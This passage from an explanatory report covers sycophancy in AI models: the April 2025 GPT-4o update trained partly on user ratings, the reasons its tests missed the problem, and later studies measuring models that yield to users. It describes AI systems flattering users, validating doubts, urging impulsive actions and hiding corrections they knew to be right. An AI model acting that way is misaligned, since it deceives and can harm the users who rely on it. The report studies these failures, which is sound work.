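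Lack of time is a more ordinary pressure. Ghafouri and colleagues list it as a common problem with preference data, because hurried annotators may judge answers by superficial features. They recommend realistic time limits, checks on unusually fast work, and pay that doesn't penalize careful judgment. Developers can't rely on an ordinary accuracy test to detect either problem. If the test comparisons come from annotators working under the same conditions, a reward model that has learned their bias will score better than one that hasn't.

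## The GPT-4o sycophancy incident of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that many users found excessively flattering. It had done well in the company's tests, including one in which a small group of users tried it and liked it. Users' ratings had also helped train the update, so users' preference for flattery could have raised both the training reward and the test result.

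OpenAI briefly explained the incident in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and gave a fuller account later the same week in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

The update changed GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model. The rollback took about 24 hours, and Fortune reported that free users got the earlier version back first.

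When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI says the update also validated users' doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. These effects go beyond sycophancy as defined at the start of this report, because a user can be angry or impulsive without believing anything false.

The rollback didn't remove all of the sycophancy. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI's April changes can therefore explain only the increase in sycophancy over the late-March version.

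### The added reward signal

The pipeline described in the first section has one reward model, but OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals. These measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. The model's behavior depends on the relative weights of these signals.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, since users sometimes favor agreeable answers. It had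 also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

The April update seems to have added to an existing reliance on users' preferences in ChatGPT's training. In its first account, OpenAI describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of how it shapes its models, and blames the April problem on too much attention to short-term feedback. A Wall Street Journal story, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), reports that an internal shift toward user feedback helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. The longer text of the story, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, adds that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Some employees had warned that overusing such signals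 could make the model unsafe.

### How a change of weights reverses the gap

A small sum shows how this could happen without any change to the primary signal. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, so the numbers are invented. Suppose the primary signal scores agreement with a false belief 0.2 points below correction, and the user signal scores it 0.3 points above. Both are mild preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first corresponds to choosing the correction 55% of the time and the second to choosing agreement 57% of the time. If the user signal has weight $w$ and the primary signal has the rest, the total gap is

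$$-0.2\,(1-w) + 0.3\,w = 0.5\,w - 0.2.$$

The table applies KL-regularized training with $\beta = 0.1$ to a base policy that agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time.

| Weight of the user signal | Total gap | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 5% |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | 14% |
| 0.35 | −0.025 | 25% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 30% |
| 0.5 | +0.05 | 41% |
| 0.6 | +0.1 | 54% |

Training with a weight of 0.2 reduces agreement by more than half. Raising the weight to 0.5 makes the policy more sycophantic than it was before training, even though the scores both signals give each answer do not change.

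The sum also suggests why changes that OpenAI tested separately could cause trouble together. Suppose the weight starts at 0.2 and two changes each raise it by 0.15. With either change alone, the gap still favors correction. With both, it favors agreement. (OpenAI doesn't explain how memory or fresher data would weaken the primary signal, so they may have acted in some other way.)

### Why the tests looked good

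OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts before release, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. None of the evaluations it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, but OpenAI had not yet finished its own.

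The company also ran A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their ratings, choices and usage with those of other users. The update stood out in these tests because users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back the next day.

An A/B test of this kind can't detect an error that is also in the reward. In the invented example, raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.5 increases agreement by 28 percentage points. Since users score agreement 0.3 points higher, the average user score on these prompts rises by about 0.08 points, which the test records as an improvement. A larger test would only measure this improvement more precisely.

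Expert testers talk to each new model before release and form an overall impression of it. OpenAI says some of them thought this model's behavior felt slightly off, but that their concerns were about tone and style and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. Three employees told them that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the update's sycophancy. In both accounts, the company released the update because the measured results were good. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

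OpenAI then announced several changes to its release process. Problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception can now block a release, even if the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B tests look good. OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations and said it would give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned an early test for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

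The sycophancy evaluations and the new authority for expert testers are the most useful of these changes because they don't depend on whether users like an answer. The volunteer test could lead to the same mistake as before if the volunteers mainly report which version they enjoy.

### Evidence about the cause

Outsiders could see the flattery and the rollback, but they have only OpenAI's word that a primary signal had held sycophancy in check and that the combined changes weakened it. OpenAI didn't publish the weights, the ratings or the results of training the same model without the new signal, which would be the most direct test. It also hedged its main claims with "may have" and "likely". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more firmly that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to conversations users had liked. Their report supports the part of the explanation about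 user ratings, but it relays the company's internal finding rather than testing it independently.

The incident doesn't test the claim about unbiased annotators, because the raters were users judging answers to their own prompts and, if OpenAI is right, they rewarded flattery for its own sake. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people reward agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts. It doesn't test that conjecture, though, because nobody compared these ratings with outsiders' ratings of the same answers.

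It is harder to say what users wanted. They liked the update in the A/B test, but many later complained loudly about it. The complaints may have come from different people, or flattery may be pleasant in one answer but grating when it appears in every answer, which would fit OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback. The company said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but how often people return is a poor measure of that, since the sycophantic version did well on it.

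The case shows that a consistent tilt toward agreement can pass ordinary checks and then appear at scale. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If an update made one more answer in 100 sycophantic, a tester who read 50 answers would see half an extra case on average, while users would receive 5 million extra cases a week if each asked one question. The April tilt was large enough for testers to sense, so the company's tests missed it mainly because none of them measured sycophancy.

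### Sycophancy in later models

When training GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used that score as part of the reward (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). This resembles the agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues proposed. On OpenAI's offline test, where lower is better, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers from the standard model were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

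OpenAI doesn't say whether the grader used in training also did the offline evaluation. If it did, some of that improvement could come from exploiting the grader's mistakes. Outside evidence supports at least part of the improvement. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites an audit by Kirgis and colleagues, who held 20-turn simulated conversations with both models and rated the intensity of overt praise and sycophancy. In ChatGPT, the average rating fell from 1.66 for GPT-4o to 0.78 for GPT-5.

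Klem and Peters then tested four later assistants on interpersonal conflicts described on Reddit. They counted an answer as socially sycophantic if it validated the user, softened criticism, or accepted the user's framing in cases where other Reddit users had blamed the person who posted. They also counted cases in which a model told each side of the same conflict that they weren't at fault. They collected 57,000 responses, partly through the consumer apps and partly through the developer interfaces (APIs) that researchers normally use.

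| Assistant | Socially sycophantic, consumer app | Socially sycophantic, API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

These rates are high partly because the measure can count ordinary tact, such as gentle criticism, as sycophancy. GPT-4o itself also judged every category except the two-sided conflicts. The difference between the columns is more informative. Three of the four assistants were more sycophantic in the public app than through the API, so a developer who tests only through the API may underestimate the problem. DeepSeek's rate was lower in the app because of the two-sided conflicts, where it cleared both sides in 43.0% of cases, compared with 82.3% through the API.

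Sycophancy is harder for models to avoid in longer conversations. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei et al., 2026) used a language model to play a user who holds a false belief or a stereotype and never gives it up. This simulated user argued with each assistant for up to 25 turns, choosing a new argument each time. The table shows how often the assistant had endorsed the belief or stereotype by a given turn.

| Assistant | False belief, 5 turns | False belief, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
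|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

In between 2% and 8% of the false-belief cases, the assistant never gave the correct answer, so these cases show ignorance rather than sycophancy. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have favored it. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, but the figures for false beliefs are already substantial after five turns.

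Tang and colleagues also read the reasoning that some models write before they answer. In the turns they analyzed where a model gave in, its reasoning still contained the correct position 50% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. In one case, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and planned a correction, but left the correction out of its answer. Ignorance can't explain these cases, though it could explain some of the errors on hard misconceptions in the last section.

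A model can also resist one form of pressure and yield to another. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about personal choices with no right answer, such as what to name a cat. Older models tended to agree more when the user added "right?" to a statement than when they asked a neutral question, and newer models tended to agree less. Adding "right?" raised agreement by 4 percentage points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and lowered it by 28 for GPT-6.1 Sol. But when users said they had settled on an option, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average.

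Parikh mentions that one developer changed its training after the GPT-4o incident, but doesn't claim that the change caused the trend. The trend probably began earlier, since GPT-4-Turbo, which came before GPT-4o, was already at −8. Parikh also warns that if developers train models to resist one phrasing, a test that uses the same phrasing will make the problem look solved.

### User ratings after the incident

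According to the Journal story, OpenAI says it adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence. But OpenAI still trains GPT-5's router, which decides which model answers a question, partly on how often users prefer each response.

OpenAI soon faced commercial pressure in the other direction. Many users found GPT-5 cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Schechner and colleagues report that in December Altman called for "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT. Altman believed that the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on user feedback. A spokeswoman said OpenAI balances user feedback with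 expert review and extensive testing to make ChatGPT warmer without making it too agreeable.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also took account of some users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. This setting lets people who want a warmer tone choose it without changing the default for everyone else. The setting doesn't resolve how much weight the ratings should have in training, and none of these statements specifies that weight.
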